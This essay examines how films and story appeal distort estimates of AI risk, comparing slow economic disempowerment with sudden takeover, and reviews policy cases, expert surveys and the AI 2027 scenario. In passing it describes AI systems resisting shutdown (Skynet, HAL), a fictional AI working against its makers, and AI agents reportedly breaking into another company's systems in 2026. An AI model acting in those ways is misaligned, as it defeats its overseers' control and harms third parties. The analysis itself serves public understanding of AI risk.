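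Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine-driven economy could go wrong in three equally likely ways. People could lose their place slowly and diffusely, suddenly at the hands of a villain, or suddenly and without warning. The table shows the estimates of a person who mistakes familiarity for probability and then corrects for each scenario's appeal as a story, first judging every appeal correctly and then misjudging one.

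| Scenario | Appeal | Familiarity taken for probability | Corrected | Corrected, villain's appeal guessed at 0.30 | Corrected, no-warning appeal guessed at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and diffuse | 0.05 | 7% | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| Sudden, with a villain | 0.60 | 90% | 33% | 50% | 25% |
| Sudden, without warning | 0.02 | 3% | 33% | 25% | 50% |

Halving the appeal assigned to any one scenario doubles its weight relative to the other two. An error of 0.01 in the appeal of the least filmed scenario therefore distorts the weights as much as an error of 0.30 in the appeal of the most filmed one. This is a problem because appeal is hardest to judge for stories that hardly anyone has tried to sell.

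Nobody has measured how much each scenario appeals as a story. Counting the films that show a scenario would measure its familiarity, which depends on both its appeal and its probability. Researchers could start with events whose real frequency they know. For instance, they could count how often films show a company collapsing in a scandal and how often they show one losing customers for thirty years, then compare those counts with how many real companies fail in each way. The result might not carry over to stories about machines.

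The model also assumes that writers pay some attention to what is likely. If they don't, familiarity depends on appeal alone, and dividing familiarity by appeal gives the same number for every scenario, however likely each one is. The equal thirds in the table would then be no evidence about the future.

### Who should make the correction

The full correction suits only a person whose views came entirely from fiction. Suppose an economist who never watches films has studied the three scenarios and considers them equally likely. Her estimates have no bias from fiction to correct, but if she divides each one by the scenario's appeal as a story, she ends up with about 28 percent for the slow scenario, 2 percent for the villain and 70 percent for disaster without warning.

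Most people have learned some of what they believe from stories and some from elsewhere. One way to allow for this is to divide by *s* raised to a power *a*, where *a* is 1 for someone who learned everything from stories and 0 for someone who learned nothing from them. With *a* at 0.2, a person who should believe in equal thirds would start at about 29, 47 and 24 percent. Dividing by *s* itself would take her to 31, 4 and 65 percent, further from equal thirds than where she started. Experiments find that a story changes beliefs only a little on average, and most of the students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed did not expect the films to come true. Both findings suggest a low value of *a* for many adults, though an experiment with a single film is a poor guide to the effect of a lifetime of films.

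Research on everyday dangers doesn't settle the matter either. Bostrom noted a widespread belief that the public overestimates heavily publicized risks such as plane crashes and murders, but he also cited a study suggesting that people estimate risks about as well as they can, given the effort of remembering exact figures. He added that even firm evidence about personal risks would need to be applied to human extinction with care.

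In the table, the correction raises the probability of the slow scenario from 7 to 33 percent and of sudden disaster without warning from 3 to 33 percent, so it does not favor gradual change in particular. The sudden disaster is close to the case Bostrom had in mind, and he thought the adjustment might also increase the probability of existential catastrophes as a group. A likely reason is that films tend to let the heroes survive, so a person who corrects for the bias should lower the probability that people are rescued as well as the probability that robots attack.

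A scenario also does not become less likely because someone has filmed it. The correction removes only the support that the scenario got from being familiar, so the estimate rests on the other evidence. The thriller *Contagion* (2011) depicted a global pandemic nine years before a real one. Viewers who dismissed pandemics as film material were wrong, but the real virus was also less deadly than the one on screen.

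Critics of AI risk sometimes count a forecast's resemblance to a film against it. In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee starts with *The Imitation Game*, in which Alan Turing has an idea in a bar, runs back to his machine and breaks the German codes within three minutes. The actual work at Bletchley Park involved thousands of people, who spent months refining their methods. Lee sees similar simplifications in predictions of an AI takeover, which tend to involve one moment when everything changes, one superintelligence, and machines with human greed and ambition. He thinks it is silly to dismiss such predictions as science fiction, but not a good sign that they read like scripts.

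Lee's stronger evidence and one reader's reply to it can both be judged without considering films about robot uprisings. In 2024, Meta was already using its Llama models to prepare training data for their successors, yet it credited 736 people for Llama 3.1, compared with about 170 for Llama 2. Lee concluded that AI would help to build AI without any sudden jump. The reader replied that self-improvement becomes the dominant force only when AI removes the last human bottlenecks, which a growing staff can't rule out.

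*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes a cruder version of the argument. It attributes some of the alarm about AI to competition for attention, because a scary story draws a larger audience than a happy one. That may well explain why people hear so many warnings, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false, since newspapers report real plane crashes for the same reason.

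### The case for comparing AI risk to *The Terminator*

Many people who worry about AI dislike comparisons with films. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, said on a podcast in 2021 that *The Terminator* had damaged the cause, because listeners picture robots that come to hate humanity and find the idea ridiculous. The pseudonymous blogger skluug answered in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022) that the films get the core of the problem right, which is that people may create an AI that is more powerful than they are and does not share their goals. Those two premises make the story plausible on screen, and they are also why researchers worry.

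skluug points out that Skynet, the military AI in the films, doesn't hate anyone. In the first film it classes all people as a threat. In the second, its operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to switch it off, and it fights back. AI researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence: systems with very different goals would all have reason to avoid being shut down, because a system that is off can't achieve anything. HAL 9000 turns on the astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey* for much the same reason. skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a program does give a speech comparing humanity to a plague.

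skluug concedes that time travel is absurd and that the machines in the films never do anything very clever. The war is roughly a fair fight, probably because there would be no film if people had no chance. On that account the honest description of AI risk would be "worse than Terminator". skluug also sees something dishonest in the usual denial. People who find extinction by machine silly will still find it silly after someone has assured them that it is nothing like the film and then described something very similar.

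The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2022) defended the analogy in *The case for Terminator analogies*. He had interviewed Piper, and the hostility of people like her to it had always bothered him. He thinks the useful part of the films is the nuclear war, which happens mostly offscreen, rather than the android. He also finds a political lesson in the sequels. In the second film, Sarah Connor destroys the research that would produce Skynet. In the third, she turns out only to have delayed it, which Yglesias attributes to rivalry among the American, Russian and Chinese militaries, none of which will stop while the others continue. So a franchise known for its villain also depicts structural risk by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, since removing one research program changes little.

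But the defense doesn't cover economic exclusion. In his newsletter, Slow Boring, Yglesias recommends the Terminator analogy partly because it separates runaway AI from other concerns such as "adverse labor market impacts". His and skluug's two premises also don't settle how fast the change would happen, since they fit Christiano's account of a slow loss of control about as well as they fit Skynet's war.

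Critics of the comparison worry mainly about what audiences remember. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) argues that serious researchers fear an AI that is indifferent to people, whereas the public has learned to picture a malevolent one. Opponents then attack the plots of films and believe they have refuted the researchers. Eden himself calls Skynet malevolent, though the dialogue skluug quotes contradicts this. His description still helps his case in a way, because if even a careful critic remembers a malicious machine, many viewers will too, and mentioning the film will bring that machine to mind whatever the script contains.

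A BBC article that Yglesias quotes compares the *Terminator* films to *Jaws*, which left many people with a picture of sharks that doesn't match the science. The comparison helps explain how films shape people's fears, but it is less useful for judging how likely a machine takeover is. Biologists can count shark attacks and tell swimmers how far to discount *Jaws*. There is no similar count for machine takeovers, so the comparison can't show that the *Terminator* films exaggerate the danger.

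Trying too hard to avoid comparison with films can also cause errors. A Vox article by Dylan Matthews, headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier", presented Christiano's two scenarios. Christiano had written that AI systems might seek influence, and Matthews described machines that are good at persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant control over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and he agreed that the article had made a mistake. He wasn't sure whether the article's theme had caused the misreading or resulted from it. If the theme came first, the article left out military control because it seemed too much like a film.

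The dispute is partly about publicity, and there is little evidence on that question. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who recalled that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew wide attention at about the time asteroid detection won political support. A comet had also recently struck Jupiter, so the films may have contributed little to that support, and Ord was not optimistic that the success could be repeated for other risks.

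### Whether slow decline has become a good story

The table gives slow decline an appeal of 0.05, which is a guess about cinema audiences. The figure could be much higher among people who read and write about AI risk. A slow scenario lets them discuss catastrophe without seeming to borrow from films. It also has the irony that L Rudolf L wanted for his tragedy, in which everyone follows sensible incentives and the world ends up dead. Readers who have heard of the good-story bias also find a scenario more credible because it is dull.

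Jedlička treats gradual scenarios as a new class of writing about AI risk, with its own conventions. He cites Krook (2025), who expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy as AI systems take over decisions and people don't challenge them. Kasirzadeh compares society to a frog in slowly heated water. That comparison is fictional evidence, since a healthy frog will generally jump out. If Jedlička is right that such accounts leave out resistance, their writers may be inventing a passive public, much as screenwriters invent heroes.

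In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author reports nearly the opposite impression. He says thoughtful people avoid the argument. They agree that workers may lose economic power but expect the state to redistribute income. When he explains why the state might stop serving people's interests, they rely on culture and democracy, and when he raises doubts about culture, they go back to the economy. Others "flinch" toward a side issue, such as whether machines will ever outcompete human masseurs, or treat the idea as Christiano's retold. If he is right, even specialists are still hard to persuade with a story of slow decline.

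He presents this as a personal account, and its obvious weakness is that calling disagreement a flinch makes it easy to ignore. Readers offered simpler explanations. One had stopped after the executive summary because the scenario seemed unlikely, and expected faster progress and more concentrated power. Another thought people had too much to read, and predicted that a recommendation from someone prestigious would win more converts than making the arguments 50 percent better. The story does grip some people, though. A senior employee of a large technology company had sent one commenter a link to the paper, with a message to the effect that everyone was doomed.

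Several researchers also doubt that there is a single story to assess. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls gradual disempowerment a useful lens rather than a distinct risk, because its most convincing versions depend either on AI systems with the wrong goals or on a few people gaining power over the rest. *Thomas Larsen's shortform* complains that the term combines several scenarios, only some of which make sense. A good name can make a loose collection of possibilities feel like one likely event. It can also mislead about timing. A commenter on the "flinches" essay noted that "gradual" suggests many decades, though the process might take between a few months and a few years.

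The slow story has some support among AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed them on the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people think the risk comes from rogue AI, "and not slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Another said the pressing danger was evil corporations, which is again a story with a villain. These answers were selected, so they don't show how common the slow story is among experts.

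The much larger *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of risk worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by the centralization of power at 23.5 percent. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among the worries but twentieth when experts in each field rated severity. If the good-story bias caused this gap, we would expect it to favor a more exciting risk. The paper suggests that risks outside an expert's own field may be more salient to them, or that the severity scale missed something they cared about. A five-year horizon is also too short to test opinions about a slow decline.

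If slow decline does especially appeal to AI researchers, they should correct for the stories they actually read. Suppose a researcher gives the slow scenario 60 percent and each of two sudden ones 20 percent, and suspects that her colleagues find the slow one twice as attractive as either of the others. If her views came entirely from their essays, dividing each probability by the scenario's appeal and rescaling to 100 percent would lower the slow scenario to about 43 percent and raise the other two to about 29 percent each. Applying the correction for cinema audiences instead would cut the villain scenario to about 1.5 percent because of films that had not influenced her.

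## Effects on judgment of structural AI risk

A wrong idea of how a machine-driven economy would arrive does harm mainly when it changes what voters and governments do. If fiction distorts expectations as the argument claims, people can be expected to wait for an unmistakable warning, look for a culprit to stop, and assume that they could still reverse the change at a late stage. Nobody seems to have tested for these errors directly, so the evidence comes from campaigns, laws and speeches, which always have other causes too.

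### Three predicted errors

People who wait for a warning may write protective laws that never take effect. Suppose a legislature agrees to expand income support if labor's share of income falls by two percentage points within a year. If the share starts at 53 percent and falls by half a point a year, it will reach 33 percent after forty years without triggering the law. A law triggered by a total fall of five points would take effect in year ten. Legislators who picture automation as a shock could easily write the first law, because they would be watching for a sudden drop rather than the total decline.

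The search for a culprit affects whom a law applies to. A legislature that fears a rogue company may license the largest AI developers or make them liable for disasters. It has less reason to look at payroll taxes, which favor software over people. It would also neglect how many jobs firms leave unfilled, since no developer decides that. Licensing may still be wise, because some AI systems may be dangerous in themselves, but it would be a mistake to think it also protects people's place in the economy.

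Anyone who expects a late reversal will see little reason to pay for human capacity in the meantime. Imagine a benefits office with enough staff to review every decision its software makes. The software makes claims cheap to process, so the number of decisions grows by 15 percent a year while the number of staff does not. After ten years, the staff can review only about a quarter of the decisions (1/1.15<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.25). The office has dismissed nobody and no minister has voted to end human review, but a minister who now wanted to switch the software off would need four times as many staff. The share of decisions that a person still reviews and has time to overturn would reveal this loss, but few offices publish it.

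Such errors would matter because experts disagree about AI mostly over how things will happen. For *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, with the reasoning behind them, from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Guests who disagreed about extinction or jobs differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and seldom over current facts.

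In one comparison, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the displacement will correct itself without new policy. The second question is close to the late-reversal error. They also disagree about values, such as how much stability matters, which no forecast could settle. Since Koçak and colleagues did not ask where the guests got their beliefs, the disagreement could have nothing to do with films.

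### Campaigners against autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the AI issue that fiction would be expected to influence most, because the public debate adopted the phrase "killer robots". An experiment by the political scientist Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young found that reminders of science fiction made no overall difference to opinions about the weapons. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter also interviewed leading campaigners for a ban and observed their events.

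In an earlier article, *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), Carpenter argued that the campaigners were responding to real military robotics. Their first concern was whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian, as the laws of war require. Article 36, the first non-governmental organization to call for a ban, compared the weapons to existing ones that go off automatically when a person or vehicle comes near. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, no campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in arguments on the floor. The speakers who brought up science fiction defended the weapons and wanted to dismiss the campaign as hype. One expert began his slides with an image from *Terminator 2*.

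Fiction affected the campaign by making the subject embarrassing. According to Carpenter, journalists were already using *Terminator* references in 2007. When worried scientists asked disarmament groups for help, the groups refused because they feared people would treat the issue as science fiction. They did not launch their campaign until 2013. If she is right, the films delayed the campaign by several years, the opposite of what critics who blame Hollywood for a panic would expect.

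Carpenter relies partly on what campaigners say about their own motives, and campaigners had good reason to deny that films had influenced them. But Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, was "continually struck" by the films' influence on the debate, according to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018). He wondered whether people would fear the weapons if James Cameron had never made the films. Both accounts could be true if the films influenced what each side thought it had to rebut.

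A survey that Carpenter cites partly supports her side. In May 2013, the University of Massachusetts asked Americans about autonomous weapons, but first asked half of them about films they had seen. Neither having seen *The Terminator* nor being asked about it first made a significant difference to their answers. Most opponents of the weapons gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgment and for someone to answer for mistakes.

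Few people would laugh at the claim that software could weaken workers' bargaining power, so a campaign about economic exclusion would not need to spend years distancing itself from a film. But it would also lack a film's help in getting attention. The phrase "killer robots" did eventually help the campaign against autonomous weapons, once campaigners adopted it.

### The stories that experts miss

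*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews held in the summer of 2020 with 25 scholars who work on AI or its future, in fields from engineering to literature. The interviewers asked which stories about AI dominate and which are missing. The scholars mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other film, followed by *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They named job losses less often as a dominant story, and only a few mentioned "enfeeblement", in which people become powerless and dependent on machines.

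One interviewee said that the thought experiments in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. Others noticed that films usually leave out programmers and operators, so the machine seems to act alone. One compared this to officials who say that the computer will not let them do something. A viewer who has learned to overlook the operator may blame the wrong party even when a person is responsible. Critics of invented villains tend to miss this version of the culprit error because the film hides a real culprit behind a machine.

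Several interviewees wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI, such as in cleaning, cooking, logistics and work. One spoke of a "story crisis", though Chubb and colleagues doubt that "crisis" is the right word for something so long-lasting. They interviewed 25 scholars and did not study the stories themselves, so the results show what these experts believed the public was hearing.

The experts may also have been wrong about which risks to play down. Almost all of them thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one scientist called the idea that AI could substitute for humans "absolute nonsense", dismissing the threat to jobs along with the threat of extinction. That was more than two years before ChatGPT. Another suggested testing stories about AI by replacing "AI" with "software" and seeing whether the sentence still made sense. This test favors dull stories, whether or not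 they are true. "Software makes more of the firm's decisions each year" passes easily. "The company's own software broke into another company" would have sounded silly in 2020, but it fairly describes something that happened in July 2026.

### Turning points in policy

Writers of policy documents use turning points too. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts that disagree sharply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto says that technology can solve any material problem if governments stay out of the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants communities harmed by technology to decide what researchers build, or to refuse it. The paper argues that all three rely on a "critical juncture logic", in which the future is more or less fixed unless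 people make one radical change now.

The comparison covers only one text from each camp, and manifestos exist to demand action. Anyone who writes "unless we act, things will get worse" could be accused of the same logic, including people who warn about gradual disempowerment. A call to act early is the opposite of waiting for a warning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to build an "off switch" for AI development before they need it, rather than rely on a late reversal. Such a switch would be less useful in an economy that could not run without the machines.

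Oldenburg and Papyshev find traces of similar thinking in government policy. They say President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, equates computing power with danger and neglects labor and the economy. That is a reasonable criticism of the threshold, but the order also had a section on workers and asked the president's economic advisers for a report on AI and the labor market. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers.

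Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, traces two possible routes in more detail. The first begins in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go. The next year it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China, and two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", and American officials soon described the rivalry as a new cold war. In 2021, a commission set up by Congress recommended large subsidies for American chip factories, and Congress approved $52 billion the following year.

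A Go match has opponents and a result, so it makes a much better story than steadily cheaper computing. But Boine's evidence that the match with Ke Jie influenced China's plan comes mainly from Lee, and a government could hardly have drafted a national strategy in the two months after the match. Canada had published its own strategy before the match, and China's plan mentioned neither the United States nor a cold war. Worry about depending on Taiwan for chips would also have justified the subsidies without any story about Go.

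Boine's second case better illustrates the search for culprits. The European Commission began drafting its AI Act after a series of scandals. Amazon had built a hiring tool that marked down women's résumés, and an algorithm at the Dutch tax authority had wrongly flagged thousands of families for fraud. The Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, credit and policing, follows those scandals closely. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added rules for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Boine points out that companion chatbots may escape the strictest rules in both parts of the Act. They can run on much smaller models, and they harm users by encouraging attachment.

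The same gap exists for jobs. The Act covers software that unfairly rejects an applicant, but it does not cover a firm that uses software instead and stops advertising the job.

However, the scandals behind the Act were real. News organizations, like filmmakers, prefer stories with a victim and someone responsible, so European legislators could have neglected slow changes even without the influence of fiction. This weakens the claim about fiction but supports the broader claim that dramatic cases get more attention than diffuse ones.

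Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found a similar imbalance in academic work on AI catastrophe. Of the 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk they reviewed, many treated AI as a humanlike rival and few considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. They recommend studying how societies are already embedding AI, because any later disaster would depend on that. But they searched for phrases such as "rogue AI", "uncontrollable AI" and "human extinction", so they were bound to find papers about machines that escape control. They also ran the search in September 2024, a few months before Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*.

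### Two presidents at the movies

In October 2023, the Associated Press reported that *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* had added to President Biden's worries about AI. Early in the film, an AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. The AP's source, deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, had watched the film with Biden at Camp David. He made the fairly modest claim that if Biden had not been concerned already, he would have found plenty more to worry about in the film. Reed also said Biden was alarmed by fake images of himself and by software that could clone a voice from three seconds of sound.

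Biden signed the executive order that month, and some people have treated the film as a cause of it. The timing counts against this, since the White House had called in the heads of leading AI companies in May, two months before the film opened. Reed's remark is also one aide's recollection of an appealing anecdote, made while he was promoting the order. The film may have strengthened Biden's concern, but there is no sign that it changed the order's contents.

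Ronald Reagan's reaction to *WarGames* (1983) is a better case for the influence of films. According to Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan watched the film, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked his top general whether that could really happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse. Fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed a directive on computer security. Prompting a question that officials then answer from other sources is probably the most useful thing a film can do for policy. A film is unlikely to prompt a president to ask about the labor share, because nobody has made a film on that subject.

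### *AI 2027* as a forecast and a story

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a dated narrative. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research until a system called Agent-4 starts working against its makers. In October 2027 a memo about this leaks to the press, and a committee of company and government leaders has to decide whether to slow down. Readers can choose either ending. If the committee does not slow down, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. If it does, people survive and become rich, though a small group holds most of the power.

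AI 2027 has a clear warning in the leaked memo, a culprit in Agent-4 and a single decision that determines the outcome. A reader who took it as a model for all AI risk would learn to expect a clear warning and a culprit. It does less to encourage the belief that there will be another chance, because in the bad ending nobody gets one. Economic exclusion stays in the background, as unemployment among junior programmers in 2026 and much wider job losses later. In one passage, AI advisers manage the losses so smoothly that people do not mind being replaced, which would be close to gradual disempowerment if it lasted decades.

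Kokotajlo and his co-authors said they wrote AI 2027 as a concrete account because this forced them to notice questions and connections they would have missed in a more abstract forecast, much as armies learn from war games. They also drew on trends, expert comments and tabletop exercises, and offered prizes for alternative scenarios. They presented 2027 as a plausible year, not a certainty. Alexander, they said, rewrote the material to make it more engaging.

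Critics objected to that engaging quality. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime skeptic of current AI, complained that *AI 2027* read like a thriller and that its ending depended on a long series of uncertain steps. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a paper on how governments use fictional scenarios, had already described the general problem. Officials who receive one vivid scenario are swayed by its detail, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters were, and tend to use it as the starting point for all later estimates. *AI 2027* has two endings, which helps a little, but both follow from the same events up to October 2027.

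Montgomery and Nelson cite an example from the cognitive scientist Nancy Kanwisher. In 1960, 90 percent of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for one encouraged the government to keep missiles ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely. Planners who had imagined a slow escalation might have built in more time to think. However, a surprise attack may have been unlikely partly because the United States had prepared for one.

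Officials can make the opposite mistake. Montgomery and Nelson also note that before September 11, 2001, American agencies did not act on warnings that aircraft could be used as weapons, because they thought the plot highly unlikely. A government that dismissed *AI 2027* for reading like a thriller could make the same mistake.

Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. He had taken a serious interest in the scenario, and his answer was about competition between countries, which is a structural risk. In this one case, reading a thriller did not stop an official from recognizing such a risk. It does not seem to have persuaded him to favor slowing AI development, and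 he had argued against heavy regulation before he read it.

### A break-in and a falling statistic

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within two months, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation, as Axios reported. The labor share of American income also reached record lows that year, but the response to this slower change was mostly newspaper articles and speeches. In October, though, WXXI News reported that a New York State commission was examining AI's effects on workers.

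The argument about fiction predicts this gap, but so do several simpler explanations. Breaking into computers is a crime with a known victim, and investigators can demand documents from the company responsible. No law forbids the labor share from falling, and no office has the job of raising it. Politicians agree that AI agents should not attack companies, but disagree about whether workers should receive a larger share of income and how to achieve that.

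The weaker response may also be justified, since economists do not agree that AI caused the fall in the labor share, whereas nobody needed a regression to establish whether OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Sudden events also get quick responses when they don't involve robots. In March 2020, Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within two weeks of President Trump's declaring a national emergency over the coronavirus. Millions of people were losing their jobs at once, which legislators could notice without any influence from films. Research on climate has shown that people find it hard to notice slow change even where films play no obvious part. Fiction could add to this tendency, but comparing one incident with one statistic can't show how much, because they differ in so many ways.

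### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether dramatic stories about AI distract people from problems it already causes, as critics often claim. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. All then said how worried they were about various risks.

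The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. In all groups, people were more concerned about present harms, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about extinction. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, which holds that people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying more about catastrophe makes them worry less about present harms.

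Legislators, unlike the people in the experiments, have to divide their working time between risks. A committee that spends a month on extinction has a month less for employment, however worried its members are about both. Hoes and Gilardi also used headlines, which take seconds to read, and asked their questions immediately afterward. They did not test films or novels, or measure what people expected to happen first.

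Polls also suggest that takeover plots have not displaced ordinary concerns. In August 2025, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a YouGov poll from that summer, 43 percent were concerned that AI might end the human race. The polls used different questions and samples, so the exact size of the gap means little, but its direction is consistent with the experiments.

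These polls are better evidence of which outcomes people fear than of how people expect those outcomes to happen. Someone who tells a pollster that AI will put too many people out of work may be picturing mass layoffs next spring or thirty years of employers hiring fewer people, and the pollster will record the same answer.
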